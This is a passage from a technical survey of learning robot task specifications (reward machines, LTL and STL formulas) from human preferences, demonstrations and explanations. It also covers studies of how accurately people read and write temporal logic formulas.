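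Rahmani and Fu tested the algorithm on the garden with random sequences averaging three flowers. They drew ten samples of each size and compared every sequence with either a third or half of the others. The table gives the number of samples, out of ten, from which the algorithm learned the correct automaton.

| Sequences in the sample | Each compared with a third | Each compared with half |
|---|---|---|
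| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 |
| 300 | 3 | 7 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 |
| 500 | 4 | 9 |
| 600 | 8 | 9 |
| 700 | 9 | 10 |

Adding sequences did not always help. With 300 sequences and the sparser comparisons, seven of the ten samples did not determine how all their sequences compare. One likely reason is that few sequences contain only tulips, so random comparisons seldom connect them to each other.

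The computation took at most about 40 seconds, but the number of questions would be a serious obstacle in practice. Learning four goals about three kinds of flower took at least 10,000 comparisons, because each of 200 sequences was compared with half of the others. Rahmani and Fu also generated the answers from the true automaton, so the answers contained no mistakes.

### Choosing the questions

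A program needs fewer answers if it chooses its own questions. *Learning Reward Machines through Preference Queries over Sequences* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes REMAP, an algorithm that learns reward machines this way. REMAP builds on L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* asks a teacher two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a particular sequence belongs to the target set. An equivalence query presents a complete automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it is not, the teacher supplies a sequence that the automaton classifies incorrectly.

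REMAP replaces membership queries with preference queries, which ask which of two sequences is better or whether they are equal. Suppose a robot should receive a reward of 1 for its first delivery and 0 at every other step. Each step is either "delivery" or "nothing", and REMAP proceeds as follows:

1. It learns that "delivery" is better than the empty sequence and that "nothing" is equal to the empty sequence. It does not know the rewards yet, so it writes *y* for the first value and *x* for the other two, with *y* > *x*.
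2. It learns that "delivery, nothing" and "delivery, delivery" also have the value *x*. Both therefore look like the start, and two states seem to be enough.
3. A constraint solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying given conditions, picks *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 from the list of allowed rewards.
4. REMAP proposes the resulting machine. The teacher rejects it, because it would reward both deliveries in "delivery, nothing, delivery", and the second should earn 0.
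5. Further comparisons show that "delivery, nothing" and the empty sequence have the same value but differ once another delivery follows. REMAP adds a third state, "already delivered", and the machine is correct.

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on four OfficeWorld tasks and ten tasks from CraftWorld, a grid world in which an agent gathers materials and builds things in a certain order. When the teacher checked each proposed machine exactly, REMAP always learned the correct one. The number of comparisons was close to 0.2114 *N* ln *N*, where *N* is the number of different sequences REMAP considered, or about 97 comparisons for 100 sequences and 1,460 for 1,000. L* would need *N* values, so switching to comparisons does not greatly increase the number of questions.

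The equivalence query would be much harder for a person, who would have to examine a machine and judge whether it is right about every possible sequence. REMAP may make up to *n* + *r* − 1 of these queries, where *n* is the number of states and *r* the number of possible rewards. With four states and two rewards, that is up to five queries.

The teacher can instead check a random sample of sequences. In the experiments, the chance of learning the correct machine approached 1 as these samples grew. Hsiung and colleagues calculate that, to be 95 per cent sure that the machine is wrong about at most 5 per cent of sequences, the teacher has to check 74 sequences for the first proposal and 130 for the fifth, or about 500 over all five. The teacher also has to supply the correct reward for each sequence the machine gets wrong, although the reason for using comparisons was that people are better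 at comparing than at giving numbers.

Preference queries are also unusual here because the teacher compares only the rewards for the last step of each sequence. "Delivery, nothing" and "nothing, nothing" both end with a reward of 0, so the teacher has to call them equal, although most people would prefer the run in which the robot delivered something.

*Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) addresses this with a successor called QUINTIC, which lets the teacher compare the sums, discounted sums or products of all the rewards in a sequence. These comparisons are closer to what people would naturally make, but harder to learn from. Suppose run A has a higher total than run B both before and after the last step. A may have gone from 10 to 12 while B went from 3 to 8, in which case B earned more in the last step. Or A may have gone from 10 to 15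 while B went from 3 to 5, in which case A earned more. The teacher's comparisons are the same in both cases. QUINTIC therefore has to guess which rewards are equal and backtrack when a guess fails. It learned all 25 automata in its tests, though the constraint solver took a long time for some of them. In the tests of both algorithms, the teacher was a program.

### Combining comparisons with yes-or-no questions

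Comparisons can also help to learn an ordinary automaton, which only accepts or rejects runs. *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback* (Shah, 2026) cites research showing that people compare pairs more reliably than they label single examples, although each comparison carries less information. Shah's algorithm uses both labels and comparisons, and allows the answer "incomparable". It assumes that nobody prefers an unacceptable run to an acceptable one. A preference for run A over run B therefore rules out any candidate automaton that accepts B but rejects A.

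In one test, a robot had to learn that after stepping in water it must visit a dryer before recharging. A program answered the questions, and it answered "incomparable" to about one comparison in ten. Each time Shah doubled the penalty for asking a yes-or-no question, the algorithm asked fewer of them and requested about two more comparisons for each one it avoided.

For some other targets, replacing each yes-or-no question took many more comparisons. One was a standard test language that allows at most two zeros in a row. With yes-or-no questions alone, the algorithm needed 16.6 of them on average. When each yes-or-no question counted as eight comparisons, the algorithm used 6.8 yes-or-no questions and 84.3 comparisons. The total was equivalent to 138.7 comparisons, slightly more than the 132.8 for yes-or-no questions alone. For another language in the same set, mixing the two kinds of question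 cut the total by more than half, from 91.2 to 42.7. Whether comparisons save effort therefore depends on the specification, which is unknown at the start.

### Measuring how well a formula holds

Signal temporal logic (STL) can express degrees with numbers. Its formulas contain conditions on measured quantities, such as "the distance to the nearest person is at least 0.5 metres", and its temporal operators can carry time limits. Besides being true or false, an STL formula has a robustness, a number that is positive if the formula holds with room to spare and negative if it fails. One computes it from the inside out:

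- For a simple condition, robustness is the margin by which it holds. At 0.9 metres from a person, the margin is 0.4.
- "And" and "always" take the smallest value, so the worst part or the worst moment counts.
- "Or" and "eventually" take the largest value.
- "Not" changes the sign.

Suppose a robot carrying coffee must always stay at least 0.5 metres from people and must come within 1 metre of the desk at some point. The table shows three runs of three steps each, with all distances in metres. In the last column, the desk condition has a weight of 2, as explained below.

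| Run | Distance to nearest person | Distance to desk | Margin for people | Margin for desk | Robustness | Weighted robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 2.0, 0.9, 1.5 | 4.0, 2.0, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wide berth | 2.0, 1.6, 1.5 | 4.0, 2.0, 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Near collision | 2.0, 0.3, 1.5 | 4.0, 2.0, 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Plain robustness ranks the close pass above the wide berth, and not everyone would agree. Weighted STL lets people adjust the ranking by multiplying the parts of a formula, or single moments, by positive weights. With a weight of 1 on the distance to people and 2 on the distance to the desk, the wide berth ranks higher, at 0.6 against 0.4.

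When a run satisfies the desk condition, a higher weight on that condition can make getting closer to the desk matter less, because "and" takes the smallest value and doubling a positive margin makes it less likely to be the smallest. When a run violates a condition, a higher weight makes the violation count for more. Reading a weight as the importance of a condition therefore requires care.

Multiplying by a positive weight never changes a sign, so the near collision stays negative and the other two runs stay positive. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, use this property to learn from comparisons without weakening safety rules. An expert writes the formula, and the program learns only the weights. Even if a user always prefers near collisions, no choice of weights can rank one above a run that satisfies the formula.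 This protection covers only what the expert put into the formula, so a run that spills hot coffee on the desk could still rank first if the formula doesn't mention spills.

The program looks for weights that put as many of the compared pairs as possible in the right order. This is difficult because a nested formula multiplies several unknown weights together. Karagulle and colleagues first remove every part of the calculation whose sign differs from that of the final result, since such a part cannot affect it. In the close pass, for example, the margins for the desk are −3 and −1 at the first two steps and positive at the third, so "eventually" takes the third margin under any weights. The remaining values all have the same sign, so the program can work with logarithms, which turn the products into sums. Standard optimisation software can then solve the problem exactly, whereas earlier methods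 relied on random sampling or gradual improvement.

Karagulle and colleagues ran a navigation test in which a simulated robot had to visit one of two regions, continue to a third, and avoid an unsafe area. They built five pairs of paths from randomly drawn weights and made three sets of preferences: an original set, the same set with one answer reversed, and the set with every answer reversed. The learned weights led to a different path for each set, so with only five pairs, one mistaken answer could change the robot's behaviour.

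Their other test used Formula 1 races at Monza. The formula had five parts, covering laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car in front, lap times and pit stops. The program learned weights from the finishing orders of 2021, 2022 and 2024, then ranked the cars of the 2025 race. Excluding cars that failed to start or finish, it ordered 81.7 per cent of pairs correctly, about the same as the 82.5 per cent average for the best of 10,000 random sets of weights. With all cars included, it ordered 85.3 per cent correctly, against an average of 78.8 per cent for random search, whose results varied widely. A poorly chosen formula can fit past comparisons well but predict new ones badly. When they dropped lap times from the formula, accuracy with all cars included rose to 90.2 per cent on the training races but fell to 64.7 per cent on the 2025 race.

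### How this differs from a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually relies on the formula for paired clips, which gives every run a single total reward, so any two runs are either ranked or tied. If the bee robot's supervisor has to choose between *p*₂ and *p*₃ and picks each one half the time, the learned reward is the same for both. Any small bonus, such as one for finishing early, then puts one above the other, although the supervisor never expressed such a preference.

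REMAP and weighted STL give every run a number, so like ordinary RLHF they assume that any two runs can be compared. Only the preference automaton can represent incomparable outcomes. REMAP differs from ordinary RLHF in that it produces a memory people can inspect, which the neural reward models with memory do not. Weighted STL differs in that it prevents comparisons from overriding the formula.

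| Method | Accepts "incomparable" | What it learns | What somebody must supply first | Who or what gave the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual RLHF | no | a number for each run | examples of behaviour | usually people |
| Rahmani and Fu | yes | an automaton with partly ordered ranks | the events | a program |
| REMAP | no | a reward machine | the events and possible rewards | a program |
| Shah | yes | an automaton that accepts or rejects | the events | a program |
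| Karagulle and colleagues | no | weights for a formula | the whole STL formula | constructed preferences and real race results |

No experiment with these formal methods had people compare runs. The race results are real data, but they record finishing order rather than anyone's preferences.

People contradict themselves, as the drifting scores in Ji and Chen's recordings suggest, so human answers would test the methods in a way that these experiments did not. The RLHF formula allows for some contradictions, since it predicts only how likely each answer is. Rahmani and Fu's algorithm and REMAP both assume consistent answers. If the supervisor mistakenly calls a *p*₁ run and a *p*₄ run equally good even once, Rahmani and Fu's algorithm puts the best and worst outcomes into the same group. Karagulle and colleagues' program can leave some pairs in the wrong order if no weights satisfy them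 all. Shah's algorithm looks for contradictions, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and discards the answers involved. In his test with up to 20 per cent wrong answers, it needed more questions as the error rate rose.

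## Can a specification be learned from demonstrations?

A teacher can do the task a few times while the learner watches, instead of comparing runs. The learner sees the order of events as well as the result, but a few successful runs fit many formulas. Suppose a demonstration has three steps and the proposition *p* is true at each of them. Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024) point out in *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* that this run fits "always *p*", "eventually *p*" and "*p* for the first three steps". It also fits the formula "true", which accepts every run, and a formula that lists the label of every step and accepts only runs with those exact labels.

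Further demonstrations can refute a formula that is too strict. If the teacher once lays the cutlery before the plates, "plates before cutlery" is not a rule. But successful demonstrations can never refute a formula that is too lenient, because it accepts all of them. A learner that picks the simplest formula that fits will therefore choose one that accepts every run, and a learner that picks the strictest will treat all of the teacher's habits as rules. Shah, Li and Shah (2020) describe an intermediate case in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, where a teacher has laid the dishes before the cutlery every time and the learner cannot tell whether this is a social convention or a coincidence.

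### Rules and coincidences

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, give every candidate formula a probability and update it with each demonstration. They consider only formulas that join clauses of these forms with "and":

- G safe: a condition holds throughout, such as "the hands stay away from the centrepiece".
- needed → F placed: if the meal calls for a piece of tableware, somebody places it sooner or later.
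- needed → ((not bowl) U plate): if the meal calls for the plate, nobody places the bowl before it.

A person supplies the propositions, their detectors and the list of possible subtasks. The program has to work out which clauses belong in the formula.

It starts from a prior, the probability of each formula before any demonstration. Each possible "always" or "eventually" clause has a 0.8 probability of being in the formula. The order clauses come from a random arrangement of the subtasks. Depending on the version of the prior, the arrangement is a single sequence, several separate sequences, or a set of branching trees in which each subtask comes before everything on the branches below it.

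The likelihood measures how well a formula predicts the demonstrations. A formula with *N* clauses allows 2ᴺ combinations of true and false clauses, and a demonstration satisfies the formula only in the one combination where all are true. Shah and colleagues therefore make the likelihood of a satisfying demonstration proportional to 2ᴺ. This is a version of the size principle from research on how people learn concepts, which favors the more restrictive of two hypotheses that both fit the data because its prediction is more specific.

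One extra clause thus doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that satisfies it, so after five such demonstrations the likelihood favors the stricter formula by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. For an "always" or "eventually" clause, the prior also favors the stricter formula by 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 128 to 1.

The doubling is reasonable if a teacher without the rule would still follow it half the time, by chance and independently in each run, as someone picking up pieces at random would. But if the plates are closer to the table than the cutlery, a teacher may lay the plates first every time out of convenience. The five demonstrations are then no evidence of a rule, but the program still counts them as 32 to 1 in its favor.

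Coincidences are also common when there are many possible clauses. Eight pieces of tableware form 28 pairs. If a teacher lays them in a random order five times, each pair has a 1 in 16 chance of keeping the same order in all five demonstrations, so on average 1.75 pairs will seem to follow an ordering rule. With ten demonstrations, the average falls to about 0.05.

Shah and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent that visited certain places and avoided threats. They compared two priors, one with separate sequences and one with trees.

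| Rule to learn | Result |
|---|---|
| Visit four places in a fixed order | With enough demonstrations, the sequence prior led to the exact formula. The tree prior had not done so after 30. |
| Visit five places, three of them in a fixed order | From 10 demonstrations on, the true formula was among the five most probable under both priors. |
| Visit five places in any order | From 10 demonstrations on, the true formula was the most probable under both priors. |

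In the first of these tasks, they also tried replacing the size principle with a likelihood that treats all satisfied formulas alike. The program then gave more probability to simple formulas that ruled out little behavior.

In the next test, six people gave 71 demonstrations of setting a real dinner table, while a motion-capture system tracked eight pieces of tableware and the people's wrists. The true specification required the wrists to stay away from a centrepiece, the demonstrator to place every piece needed for the meal, and the large plate, small plate and bowl to be placed in that order. With the sequence prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With the tree prior, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations contained an extra rule that the fork comes before the spoon, even though four demonstrations broke this rule. A strict logical test would have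 discarded the rule at the first violation, but the method tolerates some violations in case a demonstration is faulty.

The paper reports a similarity of over 90 per cent between the inferred and the true specifications. Similarity is the number of clauses that two formulas share, divided by the number that appear in either. The true table formula has 12 clauses: one about the centrepiece, eight about placing the pieces, and three about order, since "large plate before bowl" counts as well. A formula that adds the fork rule to these 12 clauses scores 12/13, or 92 per cent, so a formula can score high even if it includes a rule that nobody holds. Shah and colleagues note that extra order clauses do not make a robot do anything incorrect. That is true of a robot that sets the table alone, but a runtime monitor using the same formula would report a violation whenever somebody laid the spoon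 first.

Failed runs can help, because they rule out formulas that are too lenient. In a third test, the program received 24 simulated air-combat exercises, with an expert's verdict on whether each had met three objectives. On unseen exercises, it predicted the verdicts better than recurrent networks, which had only learned to give the most common answer. But it also learned some coincidental requirements. One objective was to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. The learned formula also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and the friendly side to shoot down 75 per cent of the enemy, because both often happened in the exercises that met the objective.

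### Planning with several formulas at once

If the demonstrations fit several formulas, the robot can consider all of them instead of choosing one. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* keeps every formula with its probability and defines four ways to act on them. Suppose the robot assigns a 40 per cent probability to the formula that requires it to visit place A, 35 per cent to the one that requires B, and 25 per cent to the one that requires C. None of the formulas forbids visiting the other places.

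| Criterion | What the robot tries to satisfy | What it does here |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | The most probable formula | Visits A, and may or may not visit B and C |
| Maximum coverage | As many formulas as possible | Visits all three |
| Minimum regret | As much total probability as possible | Visits all three |
| Chance constrained, with a risk of 0.3 | The same, after dropping the least probable formulas within the risk limit | Visits A and B, and may or may not visit C |

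Maximum coverage and minimum regret differ when formulas conflict. In another of the paper's examples, one formula with a probability of 80 per cent requires a visit to a place, and two others, with probabilities of 15 and 5 per cent, forbid it. Maximum coverage favours avoiding the place because that satisfies more formulas, while minimum regret favours the visit because the formula requiring it is more probable. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when each formula comes from a different expert, and minimum regret when the formulas are guesses about what one teacher wants.

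Under minimum regret, the reward for a finished run is the total probability of the formulas it satisfies minus the total probability of those it violates. Suppose a robot is certain that it must place a bowl. It assigns a probability of 0.3 to a formula that requires a plate to be placed first, and 0.7 to one that makes the plate optional. Placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both formulas, for a reward of 1. Placing only the bowl satisfies just the second, for a reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The robot therefore places the plate first, although this is probably unnecessary.

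A program can turn such a list of formulas into a single reward machine. Each machine state records what remains to be done under every formula, and the machine gives the reward when all the formulas are settled. In the worst case the number of states grows exponentially with the number of formulas, but many combinations cannot occur.

Shah and colleagues tried this on the dinner table, where the eight pieces can be placed in 6,720 orders that respect the stacking of the plates and the bowl. They used the 25 formulas inferred from 30 of the earlier demonstrations, of which the true one was only the fourth most probable. They trained agents in simulation and ran each agent 20 times on a robot arm and 20,000 times in simulation.

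| Criterion | Formulas used | Machine states | Runs with violations, robot | Runs with violations, simulation | Different orders used in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 0 of 20 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, risk 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 0 of 20 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, risk 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 0 of 20 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 8 of 20 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

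The most probable formula lacked one of the true order clauses, so a robot using it broke the rules about half the time. Using three formulas prevented nearly all of these violations, even though none of them was the true formula, presumably because at least one contained the missing clause. The cautious minimum-regret criterion also made the robot follow rules that were not in the true formula, so it used fewer than a third of the valid orders.

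### Letting the robot ask

A robot that performs only runs it is sure the teacher would accept cannot learn whether the plate is required. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) has the robot perform a run it is unsure about and ask the teacher whether it was acceptable. In the paper's example of the plate and the bowl, the robot is certain that the teacher would accept the plate followed by the bowl and reject anything with a fork, so neither run is worth asking about. It gives the bowl alone a 70 per cent chance of being accepted. No other possible run has a probability closer to one half, so the robot places the bowl alone and asks. A "yes" makes the lenient formula more probable, and a "no" makes the strict one more probable.

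In simulation, Shah and colleagues gave the program two demonstrations, then one to six further runs. These were its own queries with answers, random runs with verdicts, or more demonstrations. The researchers repeated the experiment with 200 different specifications for each number of further runs. Queries led to formulas closer to the truth than demonstrations alone did, and the gap widened with each additional run. With demonstrations alone, the program was about as confident as with queries, but in worse formulas. The researchers suggest that several identical demonstrations made it confident in a rule that was too strict, which is the 32-to-1 effect.

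They then had 27 people teach a robot arm to set a table with five pieces, 15 in person and 12 by video. Each person gave two demonstrations and answered three questions, and the robot then set the table three times without a mistake. Yet for the first task, placing all five pieces, the robot's most probable formula was the true one for only 14 of 21 people. For the second task, with two required pieces, two optional ones and one forbidden, it was the true one for 2 of 6. The robot could behave correctly even when its most probable formula was wrong because it planned with the whole list of formulas under minimum regret. A person who checked what the robot had learned by reading only the most probable formula would often have found an error that did not affect its behaviour.

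### Reward machines from behaviour

A demonstration doesn't show a reward machine's states or its numerical rewards. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) studied what an observer who knows the environment and the event labels can recover by seeing only how an expert acts. They assume the expert is optimal for an objective that also rewards some randomness, so the expert takes better actions more often but still sometimes takes worse ones.

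The method looks for places where the expert's behaviour depends on the past. In the coffee errand, the robot on square (4,6) goes left before it has coffee and down afterwards. Because the square is the same, the two histories must have led to different machine states. The method collects all pairs of histories that it can distinguish this way. A constraint solver then finds the smallest machine in which the two histories of each pair lead to different states. Finally, the method computes rewards that would make the observed behaviour optimal.

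Shehab and colleagues prove that the observer only needs to know the expert's behaviour after all histories of up to |*S*|*u*² steps, where |*S*| is the number of states in the environment and *u* is the maximum number of states in the machine. If the true machine and a learned machine run side by side in the environment, there are at most |*S*|*u*² combinations of the environment's state and the two machine states. A longer history must repeat a combination, and cutting out the loop between the repeats gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination. Any mistake in the learned machine that a long history would reveal therefore also shows up in a short one.

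The bound on history length can be much higher than necessary. For a patrol through four rooms on a grid of 16 squares, with at most four machine states, the bound is 256 steps, but histories of six steps were enough to recover the machine. In a different layout with hallways between the rooms, it took histories of nine steps.

The program is guaranteed to recover the machine only "up to equivalence". Two machines are equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour after every history that can occur in the given environment. A learned machine can therefore match an expert's behaviour perfectly in one environment and still produce the wrong behaviour in another. Suppose the expert is rewarded for "coffee, then office", and the only route to the office crosses the coffee machine's square. A robot rewarded just for "office" would behave identically there, so observation cannot show which reward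 the expert has. In a building where a second entrance offers a shorter route, that robot would take it and arrive without coffee.

In one of the paper's experiments, a robot has to stack blocks into one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. If it succeeds, it earns 1 at every later step. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases, nothing it does afterwards changes its reward, so it moves at random. Success and failure therefore look the same to an observer from that point, and the program returned a three-state machine that merges them. When the program was allowed four states, the number in the true machine, more than 1,000 machines fitted the same observations. If a new environment let the robot end the run early, it would have a reason to continue after success but not after failure, but the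 merged machine has a single state for both.

Estimating an expert's behaviour from data adds errors to this ambiguity. Shehab and colleagues estimated it from a million runs of a simulated two-jointed robot arm that had to reach a blue, a yellow and a red target in that order. Between 1.4 and 1.9 per cent of the pairs that the program separated belonged together, so no machine could keep all the pairs apart. The researchers therefore looked for the machines that kept the most pairs apart, and found two. They found the same two after using the true machine to remove the wrong pairs, so the errors were not the cause of the remaining ambiguity.

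They also applied the method to thirsty mice exploring a dark maze with 127 locations, using 200 recorded paths of 22 steps. Exactly one machine with at most two states fitted the data. In it, the mouse first looks for water and afterwards explores or goes home, which agrees with what other researchers had found in these data. The rewards fit much less well. The distance between predicted and actual behaviour was 2.66, compared with 2.97 for a mouse that chooses at random, and a third machine state did not improve the fit. The data therefore support the claim that the mice behave differently after drinking, but provide little evidence of what they value.

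The arm and maze experiments required someone to decide beforehand which events count. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, by Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), drops this requirement and learns both the labelling function and the reward machine from the expert's behaviour alone. *LATMOS* (2025) also learns a task automaton from sequences of observations, without hand-defined propositions.

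When the labels are unknown, far more explanations fit, and there are far more histories to compare. For the patrol task, comparing all histories of up to nine steps produced 414 million pairs, which took up about 25 gigabytes. The active version starts with short histories and a large set of candidate machines. It then looks for two longer histories that lead to the same state in half of the candidates and to different states in the other half. If the expert behaves differently after the two histories, the candidates in which they lead to the same state are wrong.

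On the patrol task, this method needed only 292,000 pairs and half the computing time. In 97 per cent of 30 trials, it had narrowed 1,152 candidates down to the true machine once the histories reached 13 steps. Randomly chosen histories left an average of 378 candidates. In a warehouse task, the program correctly grouped the squares into a pickup point, a drop-off point, a danger zone and the rest, without being given any labels or rewards.

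The groups have no names, so a person has to look at the squares to find out that group 3 is the danger zone. The learned labelling function is a list of squares, so it can't be used in a different warehouse. The method requires a finite set of states and the expert's exact action probabilities after any history the program selects. Shehab and colleagues call it a foundational step rather than a complete practical solution.

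### Adding the teacher's explanation

The teacher could say in one sentence whether the robot has to bring coffee, which the demonstrations alone could not show. Gupta and colleagues built a tool, Janaka, that combines demonstrations with a written explanation. A language model (ChatGPT 4.0 in their tests) takes both as input and proposes five formulas. The tool scores how well each formula fits the demonstrations. If none fits well enough, it replaces parts of the best ones with blanks and uses a constraint solver to fill them in.

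One explanation described an app in which anyone who logs in always stays logged in until they log out or the session expires. The target formula was G(login → X(active U (expired or logout))). The language model proposed a formula that began with "eventually" instead of "always", and so required almost nothing. The tool corrected it to G(login → G(active U (expired or logout))).

Gupta and colleagues ran 17 such cases and judged 16 of the final formulas sufficient to express the original intent. In 12 cases the tool had improved on the language model's formula. They graded the formulas by hand and gave the login formula 4.25 points out of 5, even though it is wrong. The target formula accepts the trace {login, active}, {active}, {logout}, { }, since the user stays active until logging out. The corrected formula rejects this trace because its second "always" requires the user to be active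 or leave again at every later step, including the last one. A formula can therefore get a high grade for resembling the target and still give wrong verdicts. The explanations were also unusually good, since the experimenters wrote each one to match a formula they already had.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, combine explanations with verdicts on chosen traces. Their learner keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the verdicts so far. It constructs a trace on which the formula it currently prefers and another from the list disagree, then queries the teacher on whether that trace is acceptable. Each answer removes at least one of the two formulas. The learner may also query the teacher about what is wrong in general terms, such as whether an event is missing or in the wrong place.

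In the example, a robot must deliver each object it picks up before picking up the next. The learner is given the hint that a delivery should follow every pickup, so it first searches the formulas that imply this. One of these accepts any number of pickups before a delivery, much like the promise formula that let one delivery settle two promises. The teacher rejects the trace {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver}, which this formula accepts and the correct formula rejects. The learner finished after 16 verdicts, compared with 20 without the hint.

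With a program as the teacher, the learner identified all 36 test formulas when it compared every rival formula. After ten initial verdicts, it needed an average of 6.2 more verdicts if it could make up any trace. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16 per cent. Wrong hints never kept the learner from finding the right formula when they only determined which rivals it compared first. If the learner uses hints to exclude formulas, a wrong hint can exclude the right one.

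When the learner could ask only about traces that were possible in a given environment, it needed 2.5 further verdicts. It needed fewer because it did not have to distinguish between formulas that agree on every trace possible there. As with the reward machines, the result is correct only for that environment, and the learner would have to ask the remaining questions if the robot moved to another building.

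## Can people write and check specifications, with or without language models?

A robot that learns a formula from demonstrations or explanations may learn the wrong one, so a person needs to check it. Unlike a neural network, a temporal logic formula consists of named events and a few operators with exact meanings. Researchers often recommend temporal logic because people should be able to read such a formula and object if it is wrong, but few researchers have tested whether people can do this.

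*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that called formal specifications interpretable by humans. Only three cited social-science research to support the claim, and none had asked anyone except their authors to interpret the formulas.

### Reading a specification

Siu and colleagues then ran the missing experiment with 62 adults. Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. Each case showed a capture-the-flag board and a specification for the blue team's plans in signal temporal logic (STL), the logic with measured quantities and time limits. Blue wins by reaching a flag and bringing it home without running into any of the red agents, which never move. Participants had to say whether the specification was valid because every plan that satisfies it wins, invalid because no plan can satisfy it, or invalid because some plan satisfies it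 and still loses. They earned $5 plus about 67 cents for each correct answer.

Participants got an average of 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. That is better than guessing at random among the three answers, which would score 33 per cent, but worse than answering "valid" every time, which would score about 50 per cent because half of the 60 specifications were valid.

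Participants did lean towards "valid", giving that answer more often than not both for valid specifications and for those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. Suppose a specification requires blue to reach the flag and avoid the red agents, but not to return home. A winning plan that satisfies it is easy to imagine, but blue can also satisfy it without winning, by stopping at the flag. This kind of mistake is especially serious in a safety check, because the checker approves a specification that permits failure.

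Participants saw the specification as a formula in some cases, as English with one condition per line in others, and as a decision tree in the rest. They preferred the English version, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three, so unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle. The length of the specification also had no significant effect, although no specification had more than 49 symbols.

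Participants who knew formal methods better scored somewhat higher, though the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 most experienced participants were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. However, the task was new even to them, and a real operator would know the system better and have more at stake. Siu and colleagues therefore do not treat 45 per cent as an estimate of how well professionals check real robots.

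### Writing a formula

A specification is hard to judge as a whole because it covers every possible plan. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied smaller tasks with short LTL formulas, most of them about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. They started the project after a robotics talk in which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the introduction to LTL.

In the first round, 90 students wrote questions for one another, which produced a list of likely misunderstandings. Then 57 other students, 29 researchers who had seen LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud decided whether a given trace satisfies a formula, described formulas in English, and wrote formulas for English sentences. Writing formulas was the hardest task. Both student groups got 47 per cent of their formulas wrong, and the researchers got 28 per cent wrong. Error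 rates were about half as high for describing formulas in English.

Many participants misread "until" even in the simplest task. About half of the 57 students, and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud, wrongly accepted "red until blue" on a trace where the blue light never comes on. People can misread the desk owner's rule, (not shred) U permission, in the same way. Some participants also believed that the red light must go off when the blue one comes on, which LTL does not require.

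The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". For example, "whenever the red light is on, it is off in the next step" should be written as G(red → X(not red)), where G means "always". Without the G, the formula applies the rule only at the first step of the trace.

The trouble with "eventually" is subtler. One task was to write a formula for "the red light is on in exactly one state, but not necessarily the first". A typical wrong answer was

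F(red and X G(not red)),

and a correct one is

(not red) U (red and X G(not red)).

The table compares them on three traces that continue with empty labels forever.

| Trace | Red on exactly once? | Wrong formula | Correct formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| { }, {red}, { }, { } | yes | true | true |
| {red}, { }, {red}, { } | no | true | false |
| { }, { }, { }, { } | no | false | false |

The second trace shows the mistake. The wrong formula requires only that the red light is on at some step and never again after it. The last flash meets this condition no matter how many came before it. People who write this formula seem to assume that "eventually" refers to the first time the light comes on. Twelve of the 57 students and two researchers in formal methods made this error.

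Even specialists who write about such errors can make mistakes. Greenman and colleagues list (G red) U (not red) as a common wrong answer and call it unsatisfiable. But any trace that begins with the red light off satisfies it, because the first part of an "until" formula doesn't have to hold if the second part is true at the start.

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested further groups between 2022 and 2024 in a follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. The table shows the share of wrong answers. Its first three groups answered questions about LTLf, and its last two rows come from students on an embedded systems course who were new to LTL.

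| Group | Judging one trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students on an LTLf course, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students on the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at a symposium on LTLf | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Novices, after reading a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Novices, after a lecture as well | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups did not all answer the same questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The novices' second test, for example, was harder than their first. But in every group, people judged single traces best and wrote formulas worst. Even the leading specialists at the symposium got a third of their formulas wrong. They also wrongly answered 21 per cent of the questions about which LTL equations still hold on finite traces. For example, "not X a" and "X not a" are equivalent on infinite traces, but not at the last step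 of a finite trace.

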